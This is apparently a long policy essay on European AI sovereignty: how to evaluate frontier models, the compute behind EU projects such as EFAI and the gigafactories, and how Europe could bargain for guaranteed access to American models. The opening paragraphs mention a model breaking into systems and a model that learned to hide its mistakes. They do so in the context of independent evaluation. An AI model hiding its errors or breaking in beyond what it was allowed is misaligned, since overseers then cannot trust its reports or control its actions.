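An organisation can test a model for dangerous abilities without having built one itself. Britain's AI Security Institute has never trained a frontier model, but it measured how far Kimi K3 could get in an attack on a company network. Similarly, car safety laboratories crash-test cars that they could not manufacture. Developers can also miss problems in their own models. Anthropic found one of Claude's break-ins only because a request from METR made its staff look again.

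The claim is more plausible when the question is why a model misbehaves. If the AI Office obtained a developer's training records and wanted to know why a model had learned to hide its mistakes, someone who had run large training jobs would know which rewards to suspect and which records ought to exist. A regulator can hire such people, as some evaluators have. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming the British institute's chief scientist.

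Most people with this experience got it at the few companies they would have to assess. A European project would train more people who have no ties to those companies, and they could learn most of the skills on a model well behind the frontier. But even a European frontier model would not reveal how OpenAI or Anthropic had trained theirs. To find that out, the AI Office needs to use the powers it already has.

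The four reasons therefore call for different projects. Secure access and early opportunities require a very capable model, which does not have to be fully open. Basic research and the training of future inspectors require a fully open model, but a less capable one would be enough.

### Six European projects

| Project | Money | Compute | Who runs it | What is open | Status in early December 2026 |
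|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Private investment | 3,800 Nvidia chips for Large 4 | Its founders and investors | Weights, with licence limits | Released Large 4 in October |
| Europa | A prize in computing time | EU supercomputers | A consortium led by Domyn | The competition asks for an open model | Won the Frontier AI Grand Challenge |
| AI factories | EU and national budgets | 19 centres, the best with up to 25,000 chips | EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, and host countries | Users decide | Partly running |
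| AI gigafactories | €10 billion public, €20 billion private sought | At least 100,000 chips each | Winning bidders | Users decide | Bidding closed on 12 November |
| Apertus | Swiss public research funds | About 6 × 10²⁴ operations | Two universities and a supercomputing centre | Weights, data, code and checkpoints | Published in September 2025 |
| European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) | Over €800 million private | 100 million GPU-hours a year, reportedly | A non-profit laboratory | Research | Starts work in 2027 |

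We assume that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. This is between the average for SK Telecom's chips (2 to 3 × 10¹⁴) and what they would have reached at 30% of their maximum speed (6 × 10¹⁴). At this rate, one chip-hour provides 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations. The newest chips are considerably faster.

Mistral is the only one of these projects that already sells a competitive model. According to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026), it runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres, near Paris, but has not kept pace with OpenAI or DeepSeek. If its 3,800 chips worked on Large 4 for three months at the assumed speed, they performed about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fortieth of what Grok 4 took. In September 2025 the company raised €1.7 billion, mostly from ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure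 about every 18 days in the third quarter of 2026. Mistral has done a lot with little money, but it is a private company with American as well as European shareholders, and no European government can make it keep publishing weights.

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge is a European Commission competition that awards time on public supercomputers to build an open model with at least 400 billion parameters that works in the EU's official languages. Europa, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, won. Training such a model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 25 million chip-hours if it used all its weights for every token. In an earlier competition, the Latvian company Tilde used 2 million GPU-hours to build an open model with 30 billion parameters, according to *Europe Expands Push for AI Sovereignty With Major Investments*. Winning gives Europa the chance to train a model, but the consortium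 will need customers or public money to improve it afterwards.

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the Apertus language models with the Swiss national supercomputing centre. The larger model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. The team excluded text from websites that had opted out of AI training, even if it had collected the text before the opt-out. By the usual formula, the training run took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost about $9 million at $2 per chip-hour. Apertus was well behind the best models when it came out, but it shows that public institutions can train a large model and publish how they did it. Because Switzerland is not in the EU, Apertus is a European project but not an EU one.

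### Factories and gigafactories

AI factories are public supercomputing centres that give researchers and start-ups computing time and technical help. The Council of the EU says that even the most advanced ones, with up to 25,000 AI chips, will only be powerful enough to develop mid-range models. A simple calculation supports this. A training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy all 25,000 chips for about 19 months, roughly twice as long as a training run is worth continuing.

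A gigafactory with 100,000 chips could finish the same run in under five months. The Commission wants at least seven. If each chip were 2.5 times as fast as an H100, seven sites would have about as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But they would open years later, and many companies and laboratories would share them.

Funding for the EU's planned AI gigafactories is uncertain. When bidding opened, only about €1 billion of the €30 billion sought was committed, as Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid to catch up*. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) puts EU and national funding at up to €10 billion, which the Commission hopes will attract another €20 billion from private investors. The EU's own share is €5 billion, and France plans to add €100 million, according to Le Monde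 Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*.

Earlier European announcements had the same problem. In February 2025, Commission President von der Leyen promised to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?* (2026) traces €150 billion of this to a pledge by the European AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies and investors. *Can EU's €200B InvestAI Initiative Close Europe's AI Gap*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that EU officials would not discuss their progress in finding contributors. In a June report, Open Future (2026) found that widely cited figures often mix money already spent with future commitments and political pledges. American companies also announce plans that may never happen, but they report their actual spending in their accounts every quarter.

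High electricity prices, another common worry, are a drawback for investors but not a reason to give up on building in Europe. Electricity can cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the United States or China, according to a Commission report that McNeil cites. A one-gigawatt site uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a European site paying 12 cents per kilowatt-hour would spend about $610 million a year more than an American one paying 5 cents. Building such a site costs $38 billion, or $7.6 billion a year when spread over five years. The more expensive power would add about 8% to that yearly cost.

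### What EFAI could train

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative in Paris on 2 December, together with the European Commission. According to the French presidency's statement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the initiative pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory.

The private partners have initially committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). The governments contribute time on their supercomputers, but Paperjam's *IA* reports that they still have to settle exactly how much each will give. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the laboratory's expected start in the second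 quarter of 2027.

The most important number, EFAI's computing time, has the weakest source. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) puts it at 100 million GPU-hours a year. AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles from other outlets' reports, and nobody reads them before publication. The figure is at least physically plausible. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, which could provide 210 million GPU-hours a year, and EFAI would need about half of that.

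It is also unclear whether the €1 billion includes this computing time. If the €200 million of non-private money paid for 500 million GPU-hours over five years, each hour would cost 40 cents, a fifth of the market price. That price might include only the public supercomputers' running costs, or the two figures might cover different things.

At the assumed speed, EFAI would have

100 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year

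| Training run | Operations | Chip-hours | Share of EFAI's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 7-billion-parameter test model on 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² | 29,000 | 0.03% of a year |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million | 4% of a year |
| A model the size of Kimi K3, if it used 30 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 13 million | 13% of a year |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | 3.5 years |
| The largest runs of late 2026, if the trend continued | 5 × 10²⁷ | 3.5 billion | 35 years |

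The last row is an extrapolation from Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, and assumes that training compute kept growing fivefold a year. Developers have not published how much compute they used to train their newest models, so the true figure could be several times lower.

EFAI is even smaller relative to the companies' total spending. At $2 each, its GPU-hours would be worth $200 million a year, and the private money adds $184 million. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about 130 times that total.

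At the summit where EFAI was launched, Mistral, Airbus, BMW and five other companies pledged to speed up AI development in Europe. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators Summit* (2026) reports that their projects could generate up to €150 billion a year. This figure is a hoped-for economic benefit, not an investment, and none of it belongs to EFAI. It is easy to confuse with the €150 billion pledged in 2025.

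### Matching the frontier, following it or looking elsewhere

The most ambitious aim would be to match OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's compute bill alone equals more than a fifth of the EU's annual budget, which also funds farms, roads and research. American developers cover much of the cost with money from customers and investors. Europe could do the same only with a company that people wanted to buy from, and governments cannot create one by spending more on chips.

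A group including the Nobel-winning economist Philippe Aghion and the former competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*. The world had about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. If capacity doubled every year, it would reach 480 gigawatts by the start of 2030, and Europe's 15% would cost about $2.7 trillion at today's prices. Growth may well slow, but even if the world reached only 200 gigawatts, Europe's share would cost over $1.1 trillion. Private companies would have to pay for most of it, and many of them would be American, building data centres for their own models.

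Staying a few months behind the frontier is much cheaper. The final training run for a model the size of Kimi K3 might cost $26 million. If experiments, failed attempts and later rounds of training add ten times that amount, training two new models a year would take about $570 million in compute. Europe can afford this. Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier with worse access to chips than Europeans have.

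Learning to build the models is the harder problem. Chinese developers have years of practice and can test every model on millions of customers. American officials and companies also accuse some of them of distilling American models. A publicly funded European laboratory could hardly distil OpenAI's models in breach of its terms of use, although it could learn from open-weight models whose licences allow it. It would also have to keep up the pace indefinitely.

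EFAI has chosen to look for new architectures, or basic designs for AI models. Le Fil IA gives the example of models of the physical world, which might predict where a stack of boxes will fall instead of which word comes next. This search suits EFAI's budget far better than competing with OpenAI. One year of EFAI's computing time would be enough for about 3,400 small test models.

A major AI discovery can require little computing power. In 2017, eight researchers, mostly at Google, introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models. They trained their largest model for three and a half days on eight chips, or about 670 chip-hours.

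But Google published the design, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. If EFAI published a better design, American and Chinese developers could likewise apply it the same month, with a hundred times as many chips. Designs that work in small models also often bring no benefit in large ones. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, a proposal for a large joint European laboratory modelled on the particle physics centre in Geneva, concludes that scale may not be sufficient but seems necessary. EFAI could test a promising design at 10²⁵ operations, using about 7% of its yearly compute. Anything much larger would need a gigafactory.

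Public money would be best spent on both of the cheaper aims. EFAI could search for new designs while another team kept a fully open model a few months or a year behind the frontier. That team would be ready to scale up a discovery, and it could offer its own model if foreign developers stopped publishing weights.

### A model that citizens govern

Supporters of "public AI" want governments to provide AI as a public service, like libraries or public broadcasting. The white paper *Public AI* (2025), written by Felix Sieker, Alek Tarkowski and colleagues for Germany's Bertelsmann Foundation, argues for public investment in computing, data and models that anyone can use and that stay under public control. Public ownership alone does not achieve this, since a ministry could own a model and keep everything about it secret.

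Citizens could govern such a model in several stages. Parliament would pass a law that set its purpose, gave it a multi-year budget and barred ministers from ordering changes to its answers. An independent board, which Parliament could dismiss, would hire the scientists, publish its plans and answer questions in public hearings. A panel of citizens chosen by lot would settle disputes about how the model should behave, such as whether it should give legal advice to someone facing eviction. Engineers would turn the panel's decisions into rules for training, then publish tests of how well the model followed them. Anyone the model had treated badly could complain to an ombudsman with access to the records.

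Parts of this have been tried separately. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow and trained a small version of Claude on the result. The model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own principles and showed less bias. But Anthropic organised the exercise and was free to ignore the outcome. The EU gained experience in running panels in many languages in 2021 and 2022, when its Conference on the Future of Europe brought together 800 randomly chosen citizens, but their recommendations were not binding either.

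This kind of control is in some tension with openness, because anyone can retrain a model with public weights to ignore the citizens' rules. The panel would govern only the official version and the service that runs it. That would be enough for most users, since few people have the hardware to run the model themselves. Public weights would also help the Lisbon resident more than a change of supplier would, because an outside expert could examine how the model handled planning applications. The ministry would still have to tell the resident that it had used a model.

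None of the existing projects goes this far. Scientists run Apertus, and investors control Mistral. EFAI has an advisory committee that includes Piotr Sankowski, the head of a Polish AI research institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Good scientific advice will help EFAI spend its money well, but it gives citizens no say in what the laboratory builds. Because most of EFAI's funding is private, the governments should also decide early whether investors get any influence over what the laboratory publishes.

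### Ninety-two initiatives

European AI policy is fragmented. Moës and colleagues counted 92 initiatives in four major Commission documents and found no coherent plan connecting them. Besides the projects above, RAISE supports AI in science, and *Europe’s billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that 19 EU countries are backing an industrial AI scheme worth over €10 billion. The Good Lobby (2026) reports that an informal call for gigafactories drew 77 proposals covering 60 sites in 16 countries. Vienna, Prague and the small Spanish town of Móra la Nova are bidding for a gigafactory.

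Moës and colleagues propose a grid. One side lists five aims: economic competitiveness, resilience, security and defence, European values, and foreign relations. The other divides frontier AI into five layers with 26 components. Officials can use the grid to see which components several initiatives cover, which none cover, and where two aims conflict. For example, a gigafactory full of the latest American chips makes European companies more competitive but increases the dependence that a resilience policy is meant to reduce.

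Fragmentation does the most harm to large training runs. The chips constantly exchange updates to the weights, so they work best in one place with very fast connections. Gigafactory bidders may spread their chips over several sites or countries, which will please more governments but make a frontier-sized run slower and harder. EFAI will have a similar, smaller problem if its computing hours come from seven countries' supercomputers with different chips, because engineers have to adapt their software to each type.

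Splitting the money is less of a problem for research. Nobody knows which new architecture will work, so ten teams with different ideas are probably better than one team with ten times the budget. Europe should concentrate the chips for its largest model and spread the money for early experiments. Doing the opposite is politically easier, because every region wants a gigafactory and few voters will hear about an experiment.

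### American chips in European machines

Critics also point out that Europe would train its "sovereign" models on American chips. Mistral and JUPITER both use Nvidia's. LUMI-AI, a €388 million supercomputer planned for Finland, will use AMD's, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*. The French state-owned company Bull will build it, with European cooling and connections between the chips. Having AMD as a second supplier should help with prices and shortages, but it doesn't protect Europe from US export controls, because AMD is American too.

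In *AI Gigafactories*, the European Commission says that the gigafactories' large and predictable demand will stimulate the design of European AI processors and "in due course" their manufacture. That could happen if the contracts reserved some orders for European designs. But a bidder that has to attract private investors will want Nvidia's chips, which customers already know. Eight European groups have signed a declaration on designing their own AI chips, according to a headline on Le Fil IA, but announced no sum for it. Even a good European design would probably be manufactured in Taiwan at first.

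Dependence on chips is still less dangerous than dependence on an API. A letter from Washington switched off Fable 5 within hours, but it could not have stopped chips already running in Jülich or Paris. If chip sales stopped, Europe would keep the compute it had bought and fall behind gradually as its chips aged and others installed better ones. A stock of chips would give European developers perhaps three to five years to find another supplier. Designing a competitive chip and building a factory to make it would probably take longer.

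## Whether Europe can bargain for secure access

If European governments cannot match American models soon, they could try to make their access to them more secure. Several groups propose that Europe offer something American companies or the US government need, such as sites for data centres, electricity, industrial data, customers or chipmaking machines, in return for a guarantee that Europeans can keep using frontier models. The AI Office is also interested in access. According to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*, experts met in April to discuss how Europe could "access, choose, control and benefit from" any frontier model.

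Such a guarantee would hold only as long as the United States had more to lose by breaking it than by keeping it. The first question is therefore what Europe could credibly withhold.

### What Europe has to offer

An asset gives a government bargaining power only if the government controls it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. The reverse is true of Vietnam, whose companies hold one position while four are on its territory. Liu and Turobov point out that neither a company's nationality nor an activity's location by itself gives a government control.

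The table applies this test to Europe. The last two columns are rough judgements.

| Asset | Who controls it | How soon withholding it would hurt | Cost to Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites and electricity | Landowners, grid companies, local and national governments | Years, because it affects only new data centres | Low, mainly lost investment |
| Industrial data | Manufacturers and their customers | Months or years | Low at first, high once factories depend on the model |
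| Customers | The EU, which sets the conditions for its market | Weeks once a law exists, but a law takes years | High, since Europeans lose the models and may face tariffs |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML, though the Dutch government licenses exports | Weeks for spare parts, a year or more for new machines | Very high |

American companies need sites for data centres. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, expects the largest ones to spend about $670 billion this year on compute clusters, while grid capacity, permits and political opposition increasingly limit building at home. But Gulf states are also offering energy and capital. The US government may also prefer to keep the most valuable data centres at home because adversaries may increasingly target them, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns.

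A host country's bargaining position can improve once a foreign company has built there. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in 1971. A mining company, for example, can threaten to go elsewhere only until it has dug the mine. A data centre is equally hard to move, but its owner can delete the model weights remotely. Europe would still have the chips and could run open-weight models on them, but not the model it had bargained for.

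Europe's customers are worth a lot to American developers. Centre for Future Generations' *Submission EU Strategic Foresight Report 2026* suggests using access to the EU market as leverage, with conditions such as "capability assurances or supply commitments". This leverage works best when developers have spare capacity. When compute is scarce, they lose less by leaving Europe because they can sell the same tokens at home.

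ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. If the Dutch government stopped exports of these machines, factories in Taiwan would keep running the ones they already had, though a ban on spare parts would hurt them sooner. But ASML makes the machines' light source in San Diego, so the US government could block its export and prevent ASML from finishing new machines for anyone. Such a conflict would also reduce Europe's own supply of chips, so threatening to stop exports is more useful to Europe than stopping them.

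The Netherlands would also take most of the risk on behalf of all 27 EU countries. According to a critique from the National University of Singapore, EU members have different sources of leverage and need to coordinate them. That would mean deciding in advance how Germany and France would compensate the Dutch, which is much harder than issuing a joint statement of support.

### Europe 2031 as an argument

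The best-known case for such a bargain is a work of fiction. Europe 2031 appeared on 11 June 2026, the day before the US order against Anthropic, and follows Europe's decline over five years. Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) describes a wave of ransomware in 2027, after which the United States and China ban open-source frontier models. In 2029 a compute shortage leads Washington to ration frontier AI by country, halving the allocation most of Europe gets from American cloud companies. In 2031 Washington demands control of ASML.

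Without the story, the argument has five premises:

1. AI will change economies at least as much as the industrial revolution did, within years instead of decades.
2. Better methods do not replace compute, so Europe is unlikely to catch up in language models.
3. Economies with poor access to the best models fall far behind those with good access.
4. Open-weight models will not fill the gap for long.
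5. The United States will give better access to countries that it needs.

Europe 2031 makes five recommendations. Europe should invest in energy, chips and tens of gigawatts of compute, partly with American providers, on terms that keep the infrastructure under European jurisdiction and guarantee access to frontier AI. The Netherlands, Germany and France should form a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea to bargain together. Governments should copy Denmark's labour market, where companies can hire and fire easily and the state retrains and supports people who lose their jobs. Europe should build on its strengths in robotics and industrial AI. Finally, its leaders should offer voters a positive vision of what AI can do.

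The argument is weakest where it links compute to access. Europe 2031 reasons in its compute forecast that if a continent had half the world's compute, others would "definitely think twice" about restricting its access. Europe has about 5%. Even if it had several times that share, much of the compute would belong to American companies, which would have to obey an American order to restrict access. Another problem is that the coalition's members would compete with each other for the same chips and data centres.

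Events have partly matched the scenario. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, notes that the scenario had projected the June cutoff for 2029. But the cutoff in the scenario is lasting rationing caused by a shortage, whereas the actual one was a security order that affected two models for less than three weeks. The scenario also included an open-weight model as capable as Mythos in 2027, and Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived in November 2026. In the scenario, a ban closes off this alternative, but no such ban has followed.

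### If the premises are false

Frederike Kaltheuner, who debated one of the scenario's authors on Jahangir's podcast, objects that it shows the cost of doing too little in vivid detail but leaves out the cost of acting on premises that turn out to be false. Kaltheuner calculates that hosting 15% of the world's AI compute in 2031 would take about 55 gigawatts, compared with about 2 today. Running all year,

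55 gigawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 480 terawatt-hours

which is more electricity than Germany used in 2024. American companies would probably want tax breaks, cheap power and looser environmental rules in return. If open-weight models then proved good enough for most work, Europe would have paid dearly for access to something it could have downloaded.

This is a serious omission. If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the probability that all five hold would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The real figure is probably higher, since very fast AI progress would make several of the premises more likely at once. Still, a government that accepts each premise as likely should not treat the conclusion as certain.

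Some of the recommendations make sense even if their premises are wrong. Retrained workers and a better electricity grid are useful whatever happens to AI, but chips lose most of their value within a few years. Europe could therefore prepare sites and grid connections now and decide later how many chips to install. Doing nothing until then would be risky, because a large data centre takes about two years to build.

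*Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry* objects to the idea of a race with a single ranking, in which market access and industrial capacity matter little unless they take a country to the top. It calls it odd that ASML, on which both superpowers depend, appears at the end as a liability rather than Europe's strongest bargaining asset. ASML could be both, because its value also makes it a target for threats.

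In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Jo Caudron, a Belgian author and adviser on technology strategy, goes further. He wants Europe to stop chasing the most powerful models and compete on putting AI to good use. He compares those models to a Ferrari, which is no help to someone reorganising transport in Paris, and argues that last year's model is good enough for most office work. He is right about tasks like handling planning applications, but last year's model may not be enough to protect a bank whose attackers use better ones.

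Governments can do a lot of damage with steps much smaller than domination, even if Caudron is right that no superpower could use AI to dominate others without bringing down the whole world order. The United States, for example, suffered very little from withdrawing Fable 5.

Caudron also doubts that any American guarantee can work, because American systems remain subject to American law even in Europe. Caudron cites the Cloud Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but these mainly concern access to data. The export control law that Washington used in June supports the argument better.

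### Leicht and Caffarra on Europe's factories

The AI policy researcher Anton Leicht also wants Europe to focus on adopting AI, but using frontier models. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that "middle powers", countries with some global influence but no lead in AI, can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

In *Forging a Pax Silica*, an essay named after an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, Leicht argues that neither shared values nor strategic logic has protected alliances from volatile national politics. Allies should therefore rely on "hard leverage and mutual dependency", which means continuing to produce something America wants. Leicht had already set a demanding standard in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* in February 2025: an ally's contribution must be valuable enough that a great power cannot exploit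 the ally's dependence on its models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Leicht proposed that the United States and the middle powers each specialise in what they are good at.

Leicht's essay "Alliance Engine" applies this to manufacturing. Suppose a company in Stuttgart that makes robot arms forms a joint venture with an American developer. The company contributes its engineers and twenty years of production data, and the developer contributes a model that learns to run the factory. If Washington ordered the developer to cut off access, the developer would lose revenue and data, and American customers would lose their supply of robot arms, so both would have a reason to lobby against the order.

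The competition economist Cristina Caffarra argues that bargaining for access would deepen Europe's dependence. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) says the question is who controls the system once the factory and the model have become one. *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026) adds that the model would process trade secrets, customer contracts, prices and correspondence on a large cloud provider's machines. Profits go to the side with more bargaining power, which depends on each side's alternatives, and a factory built around one model has few alternatives.

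A simple bargaining model shows where the two disagree. Suppose the Stuttgart company and the developer can earn €100 million a year together, and each insists on at least as much as it could earn without the other. If they split the rest evenly, then

company's share = its alternative + ½ × (100 − both alternatives)

| Situation (€ million a year) | Company's alternative | Developer's alternative | Company gets | Developer gets |
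|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before integration, with a good open-weight model available | 60 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| After integration, if switching is hard for the company | 20 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| The same, but the developer can easily sell its tokens elsewhere | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| After integration, if the developer has no alternative either | 20 | 0 | 60 | 40 |

Caffarra expects something like the second or third row, and Leicht something like the last. Even in the last row, the company does worse than if it had fixed its share before integration, so a lot depends on whether the original contract lasts.

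Courts routinely enforce long contracts, so Caffarra exaggerates in writing that contracts are almost never enforceable in the long term. But no contract covers every future change, and enforcement can come too late. Spotify complained to the Commission about Apple's App Store in 2019, and the Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion in 2024. Caffarra's broader point is that Europe has already tried building businesses on American platforms in the hope of a fair share.

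Both agree that Europe has valuable industrial data and expertise. Forsdick (2026), in *Can Europe’s industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?*, reports that Siemens is betting on the same strength. Their main disagreements are about facts:

- **Whether the factory needs a frontier model.** Caffarra quotes the claim that small, specialised approaches "seem ineffective on cost and on quality", and replies that open-weight models have narrowed the gap. A manufacturer could test both on the same production line.
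- **Whether it could leave.** After a year of integration, engineers could measure how long it takes to replace the model and how much output the factory loses.
- **Whether the data would stay in Europe.** Independent auditors could check what leaves the building and who can read it.
- **Whether American developers need European factories.** Japan and South Korea have excellent ones too, so a developer that disliked European terms could go there.

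Until someone runs such tests, a manufacturer would be wise to keep its data in a form that other models can use and to have a second model ready. Both steps follow from Caffarra's reasoning, but they would also improve the bargain Leicht wants.

Joint ventures could serve the same purpose. Silicon Continent's *The Smart Second Mover, Part II* proposes using public procurement and a redesigned digital tax to pair foreign AI companies with European partners, and cites China's car industry as a precedent. However, Europe can hardly shut out AI companies that refuse to take part, as China could with foreign carmakers, because it needs their models.

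Leicht thinks the alternative to bargaining, a frontier developer outside the United States, would cost far more. *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to another of his essays, gives his estimate as $500 billion and warns that such a figure could be used to argue for doing nothing.

### Three other plans

An expert group wrote *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) without funding from companies, governments or EU institutions. The strategy treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial and makes securing it the first of three pillars, alongside economic strength and safety. Europe could get this access from abroad or by building its own models, and the strategy concentrates on foreign access because a successful European project would be extremely expensive.

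The strategy does not cover how best to support AI adoption or how to distribute the gains. Its contributors call these questions urgent, and they directly affect how much Europe should offer for access, because access is worth much less to a country whose hospitals and small companies barely use AI.

In *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective*, Anu Bradford (2026), a law professor at Columbia University, looks for a third way between the illusion of complete technological sovereignty and submission to the United States. She sees the June order as further proof that the United States is unreliable. She also writes that many European companies were already starting to rely on the withdrawn model, which is doubtful because it had been on sale for only three days. But her selective approach is sensible. Europe could start with services such as emergency dispatch, where a week's outage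 would put people in danger, and accept foreign suppliers for most of the rest.

The Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, presented a blueprint on 30 November. According to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026), it contains ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps for the next 12 months. One would raise Europe's share of world compute to 15%, and another would strengthen its role in advanced semiconductors. The blueprint names six priority sectors, including health, transport and robotics, and calls for simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted financing. Snabe gives Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the US and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026).

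The Commission has only promised to review these ideas. If it adopts the 15% target, it should also set a separate target for compute that European organisations control. Otherwise, American companies could meet most of the 15% target with data centres subject to US government orders.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* also identifies industrial AI as the most realistic opening. China is already strong there, so the paper recommends concentrating on areas where security, reliability and control matter more than cost. It argues that middle powers need enough capacity, choice and bargaining power to keep dependence from becoming subordination, and that they should be able to move their work between suppliers. Being able to switch suppliers would help Europe in every negotiation described here, and would cost much less than 55 gigawatts of capacity.

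### What a guarantee would need

Suppose a European hospital group uses an American model under a guarantee, and the US government sends the developer another letter like the one in June. The guarantee would need four things for the hospitals to keep working.

| Term | What it should require | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding terms | The developer supplies a named model or its equivalent, with a fixed share of capacity | The developer serves other customers first |
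| Compute on European soil | A European operator runs enough chips for essential services | The hospitals have a right to a model but nothing to run it on |
| Custody of the weights | A working copy is in Europe, and the operator can run it without the developer's permission | The developer can end the service remotely |
| A remedy | Consequences take effect automatically | The hospitals spend years in court |

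Binding terms protect the hospitals mainly against the developer. A treaty between the EU and the United States could bind the American government as well, but Congress could override it in American law and a president could withdraw from it.

Secure access depends most on who has custody of the weights. The developer could install an encrypted copy in a sealed European data centre, where the chips would decrypt the weights only inside protected memory. The operator could then run the model but not copy it. The keys would also have to be in Europe, because if the chips needed daily authorisation from a server in California, a written order to withhold it could still stop the model from running.

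Sending the weights to Europe would clearly be an export, so the US government would have to approve it in advance. Once the copy arrived, the hospitals would no longer depend on that approval. The US government could still punish the operator, for instance by cutting off its supply of Nvidia chips, but the model would keep running. American officials would worry that each extra copy gave thieves another target. They might accept one or two well-guarded sites for hospitals and cyber defence long before they accepted copies for general business use. The developer would also have to deliver each new version promptly, because a stored model falls behind within months.

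Existing European law offers a poor remedy. The EU's Blocking Statute forbids European companies from obeying certain American sanctions, but Swift, which is based in Belgium, still suspended several Iranian banks when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018. The Anti-Coercion Instrument lets the EU retaliate against a country that uses trade to pressure it into changing its policy. It might not apply to the June order or to rationing during a shortage, because neither involves a demand on the EU.

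A better remedy would use what Europe already holds. If access stopped, the hospitals could keep running the stored copy, a European operator could take over part of the developer's local data centre, and tax breaks for the site would end. None of this would require an American court or the developer's help.

### Agreements so far

Governments have signed much weaker agreements. In October, the German government and Nvidia signed a joint declaration of intent to advance AI models for industry (Daws, 2026, *Germany and NVIDIA sign industrial AI declaration in Berlin*). Such a declaration normally creates no enforceable duties. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 is more useful in practice, but it covers only that version of the model.

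Britain's experience suggests that an agreement with the United States might not give Europe secure access. In September 2025 the two countries signed a technology agreement that covered AI but was not legally binding. That December, the United States paused it during a trade dispute over issues including British food standards and Britain's tax on digital companies.

None of these agreements combines the four terms. Private contracts may go further, but companies rarely publish them. A European government is in a good position to ask for custody of the weights when it is about to offer an American company land, electricity and tax breaks, and it should ask before construction starts.
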